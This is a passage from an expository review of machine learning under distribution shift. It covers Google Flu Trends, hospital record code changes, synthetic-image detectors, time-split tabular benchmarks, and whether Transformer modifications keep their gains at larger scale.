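Camelyon17 is a dataset of tissue images used to test how well classifiers detect breast cancer that has spread. Miller and colleagues trained models on images from some hospitals and tested them on images from another. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Effective robustness means little here because accuracy at the familiar hospitals predicts almost nothing about accuracy at the new one.

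How a test set is collected can also bend the line relating accuracy on the original test set to accuracy on the shifted one. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 network misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while scores rise steeply for more accurate models. Miller and colleagues found that, on a collection of wildlife photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch. A model's effective robustness therefore depends on which models set the baseline.

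The line relating ordinary and shifted accuracy can even slope downwards. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. A toy simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) produces a similar result using colour as a shortcut. Colour agrees with the label with probability p in training and 1 − p in the test. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.98, an ordinary learner's training accuracy climbs towards 99% and its shifted accuracy falls to 14%. A predictor that uses only shape stays near 85% on both. Because the simulation is designed to reverse the shortcut, it shows that such a failure is possible but not how common it is.

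### Lines for language models

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared over 6,000 saved versions of language models. They measured *loss*, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the correct text. Loss on test tasks followed loss on general text along a curve:

L_test ≈ K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

The E terms are the lowest losses the models could reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve a lot. Changing the model size or optimizer settings barely moved it, and replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different architecture, also had little effect. Two models trained on the same data to the same loss should therefore do about equally well on the test tasks.

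The team trained models with only about 420 million weights, though the comparison also included larger published models. Loss also doesn't directly measure accuracy. Mamba's loss on one set of science questions followed the curve closely, but its answers were never better than chance.

It is often unclear what counts as shifted data for a language model. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) cites earlier arguments that many existing tests are too weak and that natural language has no obvious baseline distribution. Test material may also have been in the training data. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids both problems by using artificial languages, whose distances from one another can be calculated. Models learned one language, through further training or from examples in the prompt, and were then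 tested on five others increasingly distant from it. Both ways of learning gave similar results, and the models did well only on the nearest language.

### Estimates without labels

Measuring accuracy on new data requires labels, which are often missing when conditions have just changed. Agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, can be measured without them. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) compares the line relating accuracy on old and new data with the corresponding line for agreement. If the lines coincide, unlabelled data are enough to draw both. Suppose pairs of models that agree on 80% of old inputs agree on 68% of new ones, and pairs that agree on 90% of old inputs agree on 82% of new ones. Applied to accuracy, that line predicts a score of 79% on new data for the learned system in the opening table, whose actual score when frozen is 76%.

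The estimate fails when models make the same mistakes. Two copies of one rule list always agree, even if the rules have become useless. A related result is that disagreement between two networks trained with different seeds tracks their error on ordinary data. This requires good *calibration*, which means, for example, that when the networks together are 80% confident, they are right about 80% of the time. Agreement also cannot detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

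Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) similarly argue in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* that established corrections for shift account only for its observable part. Their own method bounds worst-case performance, and the bounds depend on the assumed strength of the unobserved part.

### Comparing designs across scales

Researchers who try many changes on small models, as in a 2026 test of Transformer modifications described later, need to know which gains are real and which will last at larger scale. To judge whether a difference is real, they can divide it by its standard deviation, which gives a *z-score*. If each score in the opening table has a noise floor, measured as a standard deviation, of 0.5 points, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.71. The learned system's remaining loss of 1 point then has a z-score of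 1/0.71 ≈ 1.4, below the usual threshold of about 2, so it may be only noise. The limited number of test examples adds further error. Even with 10,000 images, the 95% margin in Recht and colleagues' experiment was up to 1 point either way.

A threshold that suits one test is too lenient for 20. If each useless change has a 5% chance of passing, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/20 = 0.0025, or a z-score of about 3. The stricter threshold also rejects more changes with small but real benefits.

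*Rank correlation* measures whether designs keep their order from one scale to another. It runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. In Spearman's version, d is the change in a design's rank and n the number of designs. If five designs rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on small models and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on large ones, the correlation is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8

That is high, yet the best small design is no longer the best. On ImageNetV2, the order of models also hardly changed overall, but the original leader dropped to third.

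*Compute-equivalent gain* is how many times as much compute the baseline needs to match a new design. If the new design reaches a certain loss with 2 units of compute and the baseline needs 3, the gain is 3/2 = 1.5. If the gain falls from 1.5 on small models to 0.9 on large ones, it has passed the crossover point of 1, below which the new design wastes compute.

### Splitting the data by time

Most test sets are random samples of existing data, which makes the test too easy if conditions drift. A random split of a year's mail puts messages from the same spam campaign in both the training and test sets, so a filter can learn the campaign's wording from messages sent after the ones it must classify. In actual use, a filter can learn only from past mail. A fair test therefore uses earlier data for training, a later period for tuning and a still later period for testing, as the time-split benchmarks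 in the next section do.

Splitting an existing dataset into new training and test sets cannot reveal a shift. Recht and colleagues split the original CIFAR-10 images in five ways and retrained a network each time. The network scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the held-out images and 84.9% on the newly collected ones.

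## What happens when the data change?

Google Flu Trends is the best-known data-driven system to fail publicly after its data changed. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate from search queries how many Americans were visiting a doctor with flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes that figure about two weeks late, and Google wanted to avoid the delay. A program compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points from the CDC and kept the 45 best matches. The engineers also removed some terms by hand, such as searches about high school basketball, whose season coincides with flu season.

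Random luck explains little of such a match. If the 1,152 points had been independent, the best of 50 million random series would have had a correlation with flu of less than 0.2. But the points came from only a few winters, and anything that rises every winter matches flu well over so short a period. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, called the first version "part flu detector, part winter detector". That version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which arrived outside the usual season.

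Google updated its Flu Trends model in 2009. From August 2011 to September 2013, the model's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. They were more than 50% too high in the winter of 2011–12, and in February 2013 *Nature* reported that they were more than double the CDC's figure.

Lazer and colleagues suspected that changes to Google's own search engine had contributed to Flu Trends' errors. In June 2011 the search engine began to suggest related searches, and by February 2012 it was showing possible diagnoses to people who typed symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Both changes would lead more people to search for flu treatments, or for ways to tell flu from a cold, even if no more people were ill. Searches of these kinds rose and fell with the model's errors. A media panic, the usual explanation at the time, is less likely because Flu Trends had withstood the panics over bird flu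 and swine flu, and the errors lasted two years, longer than a panic would. The evidence against the search engine remains circumstantial because Google never published the model's 45 search terms.

A much simpler model was more accurate than Flu Trends. It projected the CDC's earlier figures forward with a seasonal adjustment, and its mean absolute error was 0.311, against 0.486 for Flu Trends. Combining the two models and recalibrating them regularly cut the error to 0.232, so the searches still contained useful information that the frozen model failed to use correctly. *Twitter: Big Data Opportunities—Response* (2014) added that other big-data projects need not have the same problems. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

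### Hospital records after a change of software

In 2008 the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the record system in its intensive care units, and every measurement got a new code. Heart rate changed from item 211 to item 220045. A model that relied on item 211 received no heart rates from later patients.

Researchers had used this hospital's data for years without measuring the effect. The public version, MIMIC-III, shifts each patient's dates by a random amount to protect privacy, so nobody could use it to train on early years and test on later ones. For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) obtained the true years under a special agreement. They used the first 24 hours of each of 21,877 stays to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care. They measured performance by *AUROC*, the probability that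 a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

The researchers gave the same models two versions of the data. The raw version had 181 laboratory results and vital signs, each under its own code. For the other version, experts grouped codes that measure the same thing, converted their values to the same units and averaged them, which left 68 groups. For example, three kinds of glucose test became a single glucose value. Every year the researchers retrained each model on all earlier years and tested it on the next.

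| Model | Average AUROC, raw codes | Average AUROC, grouped codes | Largest drop, raw codes | Largest drop, grouped codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a network for sequences) | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a similar network, designed for missing values) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

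The drops compare 2003, the first test year, with the worst year after it. Yearly retraining did not prevent them, because training data from before the switch contained no values under the new codes, and for some time afterwards most of the training data still used the old ones. GRU-D began to recover after about two years of new records, but most of the other models did not recover quickly.

Automatic substitutes for the experts did less well. *Principal component analysis* (PCA), which compresses many correlated measurements into a few combinations, gave worse results over time than the raw codes. Another method grouped codes by matching their written descriptions to a medical dictionary. It partly sustained the performance of logistic regression and GRU-D but did not help the random forest or the LSTM recover.

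Engineering protected the models here, but the experts knew both record systems when they wrote the groups. A list from 2005 would not have contained item 220045, and a model that used that list would have failed too. Somebody has to update the list when the codes change. This requires knowing what each code measures but no new patient outcomes, so a hospital could do it on the day of the switch, whereas retraining has to wait for data from new patients. Nestor and colleagues acknowledge that their groups are specific to this database and that other record systems would need new ones.

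### Detectors of synthetic images

Anyone who builds a detector of computer-generated images must expect new generators. Around 2020 most such images came from *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), in which one network makes images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. *Diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, then largely replaced GANs. The way GANs enlarge an image often leaves a regular pattern in its fine detail that diffusion images mostly lack.

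*Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) tested a leading detector of the time, trained on 360,000 real photographs and 360,000 images from one GAN, ProGAN. The detector classified more than 99% of real photographs correctly and caught 59% to 63% of the fakes from two other GANs. It caught only 3% to 5% of the fakes from two diffusion models and an open version of the image generator DALL-E, because it had learned to recognise the GAN pattern and classified everything else as real.

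Ojha and colleagues then tried features not trained for the task, taken from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. They kept CLIP's weights frozen and used the same ProGAN images as before to fit only a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of CLIP's 768 output numbers. Accuracy on diffusion and DALL-E images was about 82%, against 53% to 58% for versions of the older detector.

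When the researchers trained all of CLIP's weights on the ProGAN task, accuracy on the same unfamiliar images fell to between 50% and 54%. The architecture and training images were the same in both cases, so the drop came from training the features themselves on the narrow task. Features from networks trained on ImageNet also did worse than CLIP's, so broad pretraining mattered too.

Resetting the threshold, which fixed the phishing classifiers described earlier, helped less here. Ojha and colleagues gave the older detector the best possible threshold for each test set, chosen using that set's labels. The detector's average accuracy rose from 64.7% to 76.3%, still below the linear probe's 81.4%.

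Hand-designed inputs were no more reliable than learned ones. One detector used each image's frequency spectrum, where the GAN pattern is easy to find. Trained on images from a generator called CycleGAN, it scored over 99% on CycleGAN and one other GAN, but between 48% and 52% on the remaining 17 test sets. Another detector, which used counts of neighbouring pixel values, reached about 70% on a diffusion model. Even the frozen CLIP features did worse than the older detector on two older generators, CRN and IMLE. The linear probe scored 59.5% on CRN and 72.0% on IMLE, while the older detector scored 87.6% and 94.1%.

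Recent work has kept the pretrained features and improved how detectors use them. *Leveraging Hierarchical Image-Text Misalignment for Universal Fake Image Detection* (2025) introduced a CLIP-based method that beat the 2023 probe by only 1.71 points of average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks fakes above real images. It beat DIRE, a detector designed for diffusion images, by 11.33 points. The method in *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026), whose training fakes all came from ProGAN, averaged 97.3% accuracy on Ojha and colleagues' benchmark, where the best earlier method had reached 94.6%.

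Newer pretrained networks also help. Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, trained linear probes on images from one diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and tested them on ten generators. Average AUROC was 84.9% with an open version of CLIP and 98.8% with the largest version of DINOv3, which Meta trained on unlabeled images. A much smaller DINOv3 averaged 89.6% and scored only 73.2% on Adobe's Firefly. The largest version did almost perfectly on two generators that were released after DINOv3 and have quite different architectures, so test images leaking into its training data cannot explain that result.

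Cozzolino and colleagues also looked for the cue that these probes use. They turned real photographs partway into noise and had a diffusion model regenerate them, which gave near-identical copies. The detector's score rose towards "fake" well before the copies visibly changed, so it was not responding to mistakes in the image's content. They then mixed each photograph with its copy, taking the broad variations in brightness and colour from one and the fine detail from the other. The verdict depended mostly on which image supplied the broad variations. Compression and resizing mainly damage fine detail, which would explain why they hardly affect these detectors. The analysis covered only two versions of Stable Diffusion, and all ten test generators were diffusion models, so the experiment tested a smaller change than the one from GANs to diffusion.

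Light adaptation of DINOv3 to the task with LoRA raised the average further, to 99.5%. This is compatible with the result from training all of CLIP, because LoRA trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Performance also depends on how a detector uses the frozen features. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) found that an encoder called PE scored below DINOv3 with an ordinary linear probe, although PE's features separated real from generated images more clearly among close neighbours. A low probe score can therefore understate how well the features distinguish real images from generated ones.

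*Where Detectors Fail* (2026) attributes detector failures to training images that cover too little of what generators can produce, a problem that more images of the same kind do not fix. Its method steers a generator towards realistic images that are hard for the current detector and adds them to the training set. Across seven benchmarks, this beat a recent leading method by 4.6% on average.

### Does the ranking of methods change when tests follow time?

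Much commercial data comes in tables, with a row for each customer or transaction. On such data, neural networks compete with *gradient-boosted trees*, which are sequences of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the trees before. Until recently, most academic comparisons split these tables into training and test rows at random. In 2024 Ivan Rubachev and colleagues released TabReD, a benchmark of eight industrial datasets with many engineered features, and tested methods on rows recorded later than the training rows. Boosted trees and fairly simple networks did best, while more elaborate networks, including some that retrieve similar training rows for each prediction, lost the advantage they had shown on older benchmarks.

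Random splits favour retrieval methods because they put closely related rows on both sides, much as they do with messages from one spam campaign. But TabReD's datasets also differ from the older ones in their features, so the split explains only part of the difference between benchmarks. Rubachev and colleagues also made a cleaner comparison, between two splits of the same data, and found that the ranking of methods changed there too.

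The hospital study contains a similar reversal. When Nestor and colleagues mixed the years at random, PCA beat the raw codes for logistic regression (0.79 against 0.71) and for the LSTM (0.75 against 0.70). PCA was consistently worse on future years. The ranking of the models changed less than the ranking of the features. The random forest scored highest with both raw and grouped codes, whichever way the researchers split the data. They also cite an earlier study of wound healing in which complex models beat simple ones on randomly split records but lost that advantage on later patients.

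How engineers choose a model's settings can matter as much as the method they use. In 2025 Hao-Run Cai and Han-Jia Ye reported that deep tabular models often did better on future data when the tuning set was a random sample of past rows. Engineers usually reserve the latest period for tuning, which keeps the most recent rows out of training and widens the gap between training and use. Splitting data by time may therefore be better for testing than for tuning.

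### What makes learned features sturdier?

When one feature already predicts the labels, training a network to predict them does not require it to learn a second. Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, tested whether training without labels avoids this problem. They compared supervised training with *self-supervised* methods, which train a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one image, and *autoencoders*, which compress an image and then reconstruct it.

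In an artificial test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or a plane. During training, a 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a plane, so a network could predict the label from the digit alone. The researchers then froze the features, broke the link between digits and photographs, and fitted a new linear classifier to tell cars from planes. Its accuracy was 86.1% with self-supervised features, 79.9% with autoencoder features and 51.5%, close to chance, with supervised features, which had kept almost no information about cars and planes.

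Self-supervised training showed less of an advantage on real data. On the tissue images of Camelyon17, self-supervised features scored 89.8% at the new hospital and supervised ones 86.8%. On satellite photographs, supervised features did better, scoring 35.6% in the worst-scoring group against 29.6%. Shi and colleagues emphasise that supervised accuracy fell by 37.7 points on the photographs and self-supervised accuracy by only 9.1. But the supervised model started at about 73% and the self-supervised model at about 39%, and a model that starts lower has fewer points to lose. Training without labels clearly helps when a shortcut perfectly predicts the label in the training data, as in the artificial test, but few real datasets are that extreme.

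Such a difference in starting points cannot explain CLIP's high effective robustness, which already accounts for ordinary accuracy. In 2022 Alex Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes: the number of training images, their variety, the use of captions in training, the use of text at test time, and the training objective. Variety was the main cause, and the others contributed little or nothing. The team recovered the original captions of many ImageNet photographs and trained a CLIP-style model on the captioned images, but it was no more robust than an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

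Some of CLIP's apparent robustness comes from a training set so broad that it includes images like those in the test, which is then no longer a large shift. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence against this explanation from an experiment in which CLIP stayed robust after researchers removed the training images most similar to the test images. But when some of the same researchers later removed whole visual styles, leaving only natural photographs for training, the model lost much of its performance on drawings and paintings.

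Zhang and colleagues also found that good features are hard to copy. They trained new networks to reproduce CLIP's output for each training image. The copies did about as well as CLIP on familiar images, but closed only about half the gap in effective robustness between ordinary networks and CLIP on the ImageNet tests. They closed less of the gap on wildlife photographs and on a set of photographs, sketches and paintings.

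They offer an explanation that does not depend on shortcuts. In many networks, a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose that green backgrounds are equally common in pictures of dogs and cats, with an average strength of 0.5 in each, and that a neuron is learning to respond to dogs. Training raises its weight on green for each dog picture that activates it and lowers the weight for each cat picture that does. If both kinds of picture activate the neuron equally, the average changes cancel:

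½ × 0.5 − ½ × 0.5 = 0

Once the neuron responds only to dogs, the second term becomes zero and the weight on green keeps growing by an average of 0.25 per picture, in units of the learning rate. The network learns the background even though the background carries no information about the label. Zhang and colleagues call this *feature contamination*. If the dog's shape contributes 1.0 to the neuron's sum and the background contributes 0.6, the total in training is 1.6. In a setting where the background contributes −0.6, the total falls to 0.4, and if the background contributes −1.0 or less, the neuron stops responding to dogs.

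The researchers prove that this happens in an idealised two-layer network, but not if the neurons are purely linear, because the changes then always cancel. In deep networks they found neurons that respond to only a few classes, as the theory predicts, but this is indirect evidence. The copying experiment also has a simpler explanation, which is that the copies were required to match CLIP only on the narrower training set. Both accounts imply that a good training target cannot replace varied data. Zhang and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that varied pretraining reduces the contamination by making features combine more linearly.

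### Can a training method do the same job?

For years researchers designed training methods to withstand distribution shift. A typical method takes data from several sources, such as photographs, sketches and paintings, and penalises features whose relationship to the label varies between sources. Papers on these methods regularly reported gains over ordinary training, but they used different networks, datasets and amounts of tuning.

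In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz released DomainBed to compare the methods fairly. They tested more than a dozen on seven image collections, using the same network and number of random hyperparameter trials for each, and held one source back for testing. No method beat ordinary training by more than about one percentage point on average. They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, because in real use nobody has labels from the new source to guide the choice.

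Later results mostly agree. Zhang and colleagues report that on WILDS, a second large benchmark, there was also no method with a significant advantage in fair comparisons. Averaging a network's weights over the later part of training, a technique published in 2021, scored one to two points higher than the best earlier methods. As of 2024, Zhang and colleagues judged pretraining on more varied data the most effective remedy, and the image detectors of 2025 and 2026 rely on it.

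In the cases with known causes, a feature kept working when the change did not affect its connection to the answer. A sick patient's blood glucose does not depend on the hospital's software, but the code used to record it does. The number of searches for flu treatments depends on what a search engine suggests as well as on how many people are ill. Whether a person or a program had chosen the feature predicted less well whether it would keep working. Groups defined by experts protected the hospital models, but a hand-designed frequency spectrum failed on almost every new generator.

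It is much easier to tell whether a feature keeps working after conditions change than before. Engineers can check in advance whether it works across the conditions they already have data for, but results from DomainBed suggest that data from a few sources is not enough for an algorithm to do this reliably. Pretraining on hundreds of millions of varied images covers far more conditions. The hospital's experts needed no such data because they knew what each code measured.

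## Do changes that help small models also help large ones?

Training a large language model costs too much to repeat for every new idea, so engineers usually try ideas on small models and keep the ones that work. Almost all of these models are *Transformers*, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A Transformer represents each *token* (a word or part of a word) as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. In the first, *attention*, every token collects information from the tokens before it. The network scores how relevant each of those tokens is, and a function called *softmax* turns the n scores z into positive weights that sum to one:

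wᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

The layer then uses these weights to give the token an average of the others' information. The second part, a *feed-forward network*, processes each token separately. The layer adds each part's output to that part's input, and *normalization* steps keep the vectors at a steady size.

A modification changes only one of these pieces. QK-Norm, for example, normalizes the vectors that attention compares to get its scores. Softpick subtracts 1/n from each softmax weight and replaces negative results with zero, so attention can exclude irrelevant words completely.

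### Two checks, five years apart

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested more than 40 published modifications on one model of about 220 million parameters, using the same code and training recipe. Most did not meaningfully improve it. According to the technology news site Synced (2021), those that did help were fairly minor changes, changes that made the model larger or slower, or changes invented in the same codebase the researchers used. This last group suggests, as Narang and colleagues suspected, that some gains depend on details of the code that the inventors did not mention.

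Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with newer modifications and larger models. They tested 19 modifications (the paper's count of 20 includes the unmodified baseline). They built each variant with 1.2 billion parameters, trained it on 23 billion tokens with identical settings, and averaged its accuracy over 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading. Three baseline runs with different seeds averaged 48.3%, and their standard deviation of 0.21 points served as the noise floor.

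Of the 19 variants, seven scored within two standard deviations of the baseline, six scored lower and six scored higher. After a Bonferroni correction, only two of the six improvements, Softpick and HybridNorm, remained significant. (HybridNorm moves one normalization step in each layer from before the feed-forward part to after the addition.) Even these two results are less certain than they appear. HybridNorm had only one run at this size. Softpick had three, but it got the extra runs because it was the strongest variant of its kind. Comparing those three runs with the three baseline runs gives p = 0.0053, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.05/19 ≈ 0.0026.

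Zhao and colleagues then trained the baseline and 12 of the variants with 3 billion parameters. The table shows the most promising eight.

| Variant | What it changes | Gain at 1.2B (points) | Gain at 3B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets small attention weights to zero | +0.93 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | Position of a normalization step | +0.67 | Training failed |
| QK-Norm | Normalizes the vectors that attention compares | +0.53 | +1.39 |
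| Sandwich Norm | Normalizes before and after each part | +0.51 | +0.99 |
| ReLU² | Feed-forward network | +0.49 | +0.93 |
| Selective Attention | Masks distracting tokens | +0.45 | +1.07 |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | Attention and feed-forward network | +0.34 | +1.69 |
| Selective Attention + QK-Norm | Two changes to attention | +0.23 | +1.18 |

HybridNorm *diverged*, meaning its numbers grew out of control until training broke down. All three seeds failed between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000, so bad luck is not the explanation. The researchers attribute the failure to the normalization step, because earlier work found that placing it after the addition lets the variation in the vectors grow from layer to layer, and the larger model has 28 layers instead of 24. The larger model is also wider and kept the same learning rate, so depth may not be the only cause. Two other variants, SSMax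 and HyperConnections, also diverged, but they had already scored far below the baseline at 1.2B.

The seven variants that finished all beat the 3B baseline, but they ranked differently than at 1.2B. The two whose results looked most like noise at 1.2B came first and third, while Softpick dropped from first to sixth. Zhao and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.27 between the two sizes. Applying Spearman's formula to their published scores gives −0.43, but with only seven variants, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

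All seven of those gains are measured against a single baseline run, so if that run scored low by chance, every variant would look better. Noise as small as that seen at 1.2B could not explain gains of 0.93 points or more, but nobody has measured the noise at 3B. The researchers also chose these seven because they had scored above the baseline at 1.2B. They did not test whether a variant that had scored slightly below it, such as DenseFormer, would also beat the baseline at 3B.

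The main limitation is that Zhao and colleagues did not tune each variant separately. They kept the recipe fixed so that differences in tuning effort could not distort the comparison, but the recipe suits ordinary models of the baseline's type. LayerScale, for example, multiplies each part's output by a factor that starts at 0.0001 and grows during training, and its inventors had adjusted other settings to match. Under the shared recipe it lost 0.9 points, perhaps because the factors grew too slowly. HyperConnections was also a simplified version that lacked some of the original's connections. The results therefore show whether a modification works when someone adds it to a standard recipe, as many engineers would, but not how well it can work.

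### Similar loss, different ability

Many comparisons of architectures report only the loss on ordinary text, because it takes little compute to measure and is less noisy than test scores. Zhao and colleagues found that a small increase in this loss can accompany a large drop in test scores. They tested *sigmoid attention*, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1/n that does not depend on the other tokens' scores, so the weights need not sum to one. Its loss was only about 2.4% higher than the baseline's, but its average test score was 16 points lower.

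| Model (1.2B) | Loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Softpick | 2.481 | 49.2% |
| Baseline | 2.489 | 48.3% |
| Sigmoid attention | 2.547 | 32.2% |
| SSMax | 2.563 | 42.1% |
| AttnRes | 2.817 | 42.2% |

Ten of the 12 tests offer two to four possible answers, so random guessing would average about 30%. The model with sigmoid attention had lost nearly all the abilities the tests measure, but it predicted ordinary text almost as well as the baseline. SSMax, which rescales the attention scores, and AttnRes, which mixes the outputs of earlier layers, reached the same score with very different losses.

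Zhao and colleagues think sigmoid attention spreads its weight too thinly to pick out a single important word. Their best evidence is that accuracy fell from 42% to almost zero on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. This explanation can't be complete, because they report losses of only 3 to 8 points on each of the other tests, and those figures imply an average drop of at most 11 points.

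Text length may also have contributed, though the researchers do not examine it. The formulas for sigmoid attention and SSMax both contain the length n. Training and validation texts were all 1,024 tokens long, while most test questions are shorter. If the program uses the actual length, the same scores produce sigmoid weights four times as large in a 256-token question as in training, and the log n by which SSMax multiplies its scores is 20% smaller. Part of the gap would then come from an ordinary distribution shift, which a loss measured on 1,024-token texts could not reveal.

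The low scores of sigmoid attention and SSMax are compatible with Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that architecture hardly affects the relationship between loss on general text and loss on test tasks. This is because a model's preferred answer can change from right to wrong while its loss on the test stays close to normal.

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2023) found that models with the same loss can differ widely in ability. They trained ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, and then finetuned them on language tasks. One was MLP-Mixer, which combines tokens in fixed learned proportions instead of using attention. The largest MLP-Mixer and a Transformer a quarter of its size both had a loss of 1.61, but the MLP-Mixer scored 58.9 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and the Transformer scored 78.3.

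### Designs that fall behind as they grow

Tay and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether architectures keep the same performance ranking as they grow. The Evolved Transformer, which was found by automated search, had a slight lead at the two smallest sizes but lost it at larger ones.

| Size | Ordinary Transformer, SuperGLUE | Evolved Transformer, SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 56.9 | 57.1 |
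| Small | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Base | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| XL | 81.5 | 78.3 |

The small Evolved Transformer's early lead is weak evidence, because it had 79 million parameters and its rival had 60 million. A single reversal can also mislead. A Transformer with a gated feed-forward network was 0.5 points ahead of the ordinary one at the base size, 4.0 behind at the large size and 1.4 ahead at the largest. Anyone who stopped testing at the large size would have rejected it, but gated feed-forward networks later became standard, and Zhao and colleagues' baseline has one.

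Some differences in how designs scale are too large to be noise. Performer, which replaces attention with an approximation that uses less compute, fell from 53.4 to 52.4 on SuperGLUE between the base and large sizes, while the ordinary Transformer rose from 74.0 to 78.3. Tay and colleagues found that the ordinary Transformer improved fastest as compute increased, although it wasn't the best at every size. They advise caution before spending heavily on a design that drastically changes attention.

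### A gain that grows with scale

Small tests can also make a change look less valuable than it is. Before the Transformer, the LSTM was a common network for text. It reads one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of network at many sizes, with a separate learning-rate search for each. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to bring the loss within 3.4 of the lowest possible value, and 29 times as much to bring it within 2.5.

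The advantage grows because the two networks improve at different rates. Write ℓ for the loss above its floor, which the researchers put at 1.9, and C for compute. For each architecture they fitted

ℓ = A × C^(−α), or equivalently C = (A/ℓ)^(1/α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Halving ℓ takes about 2^(1/0.093) ≈ 1,700 times as much compute with a Transformer and 2^(1/0.067) ≈ 31,000 times as much with an LSTM, so each halving multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 18. Going from 3.4 to 2.5 is a little less than half of a halving, and it multiplies the advantage by 3.6, from 7.9 to roughly 29. According to the formula, the two networks need equal compute at an ℓ of around 5.5, where neither has learned much, so a comparison of very tiny models might have shown no reason to switch.

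Most other changes gave an advantage that grew little or not at all with scale. Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, kept a roughly constant advantage over stochastic gradient descent (SGD) across the sizes tested. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" Transformer by undoing four improvements made since 2017, to the feed-forward network, the normalization, the way the model encodes word order and the learning-rate schedule. Its exponent was 0.089, so the modern version's advantage grows only about 1.4-fold with each halving of ℓ.

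The four improvements also overlapped, so multiplying their separate gains overestimates the total. The product predicts that the modern Transformer needs 3.55 times less compute than the retro one, but the fitted curves gave only 1.33 times less and individual training runs gave 2.7 times less.

The largest model in these small experiments had 29 million parameters, about a fortieth as many as Zhao and colleagues' smaller model. Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 2023 compute budgets and estimated that all the improvements they considered, including some taken from other studies, together give a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM. Even with the curves anchored to measured results, changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction gives estimates from 485 to 35,860. They also found little published guidance on scaling LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow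 the gap. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the trend within the tested range much better than it supports the size of the trend beyond that range.

### A gain that vanished, and why

In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) identified why the benefit of smaller initial weights nearly disappeared in a larger model. Engineers usually give a network's random initial weights a standard deviation of about 1/√d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. Hang and colleagues tried 1/d, which for d = 2,048 means 0.0005 instead of 0.022. This lowered the loss by about 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion parameters, but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion.

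At 1.5 billion parameters, small initialization improved the loss by only 0.003. When Zhao and colleagues trained their baseline on two kinds of hardware with otherwise matching settings, the losses differed by 0.015. Someone testing only at that model size would reasonably have dropped small initialization.

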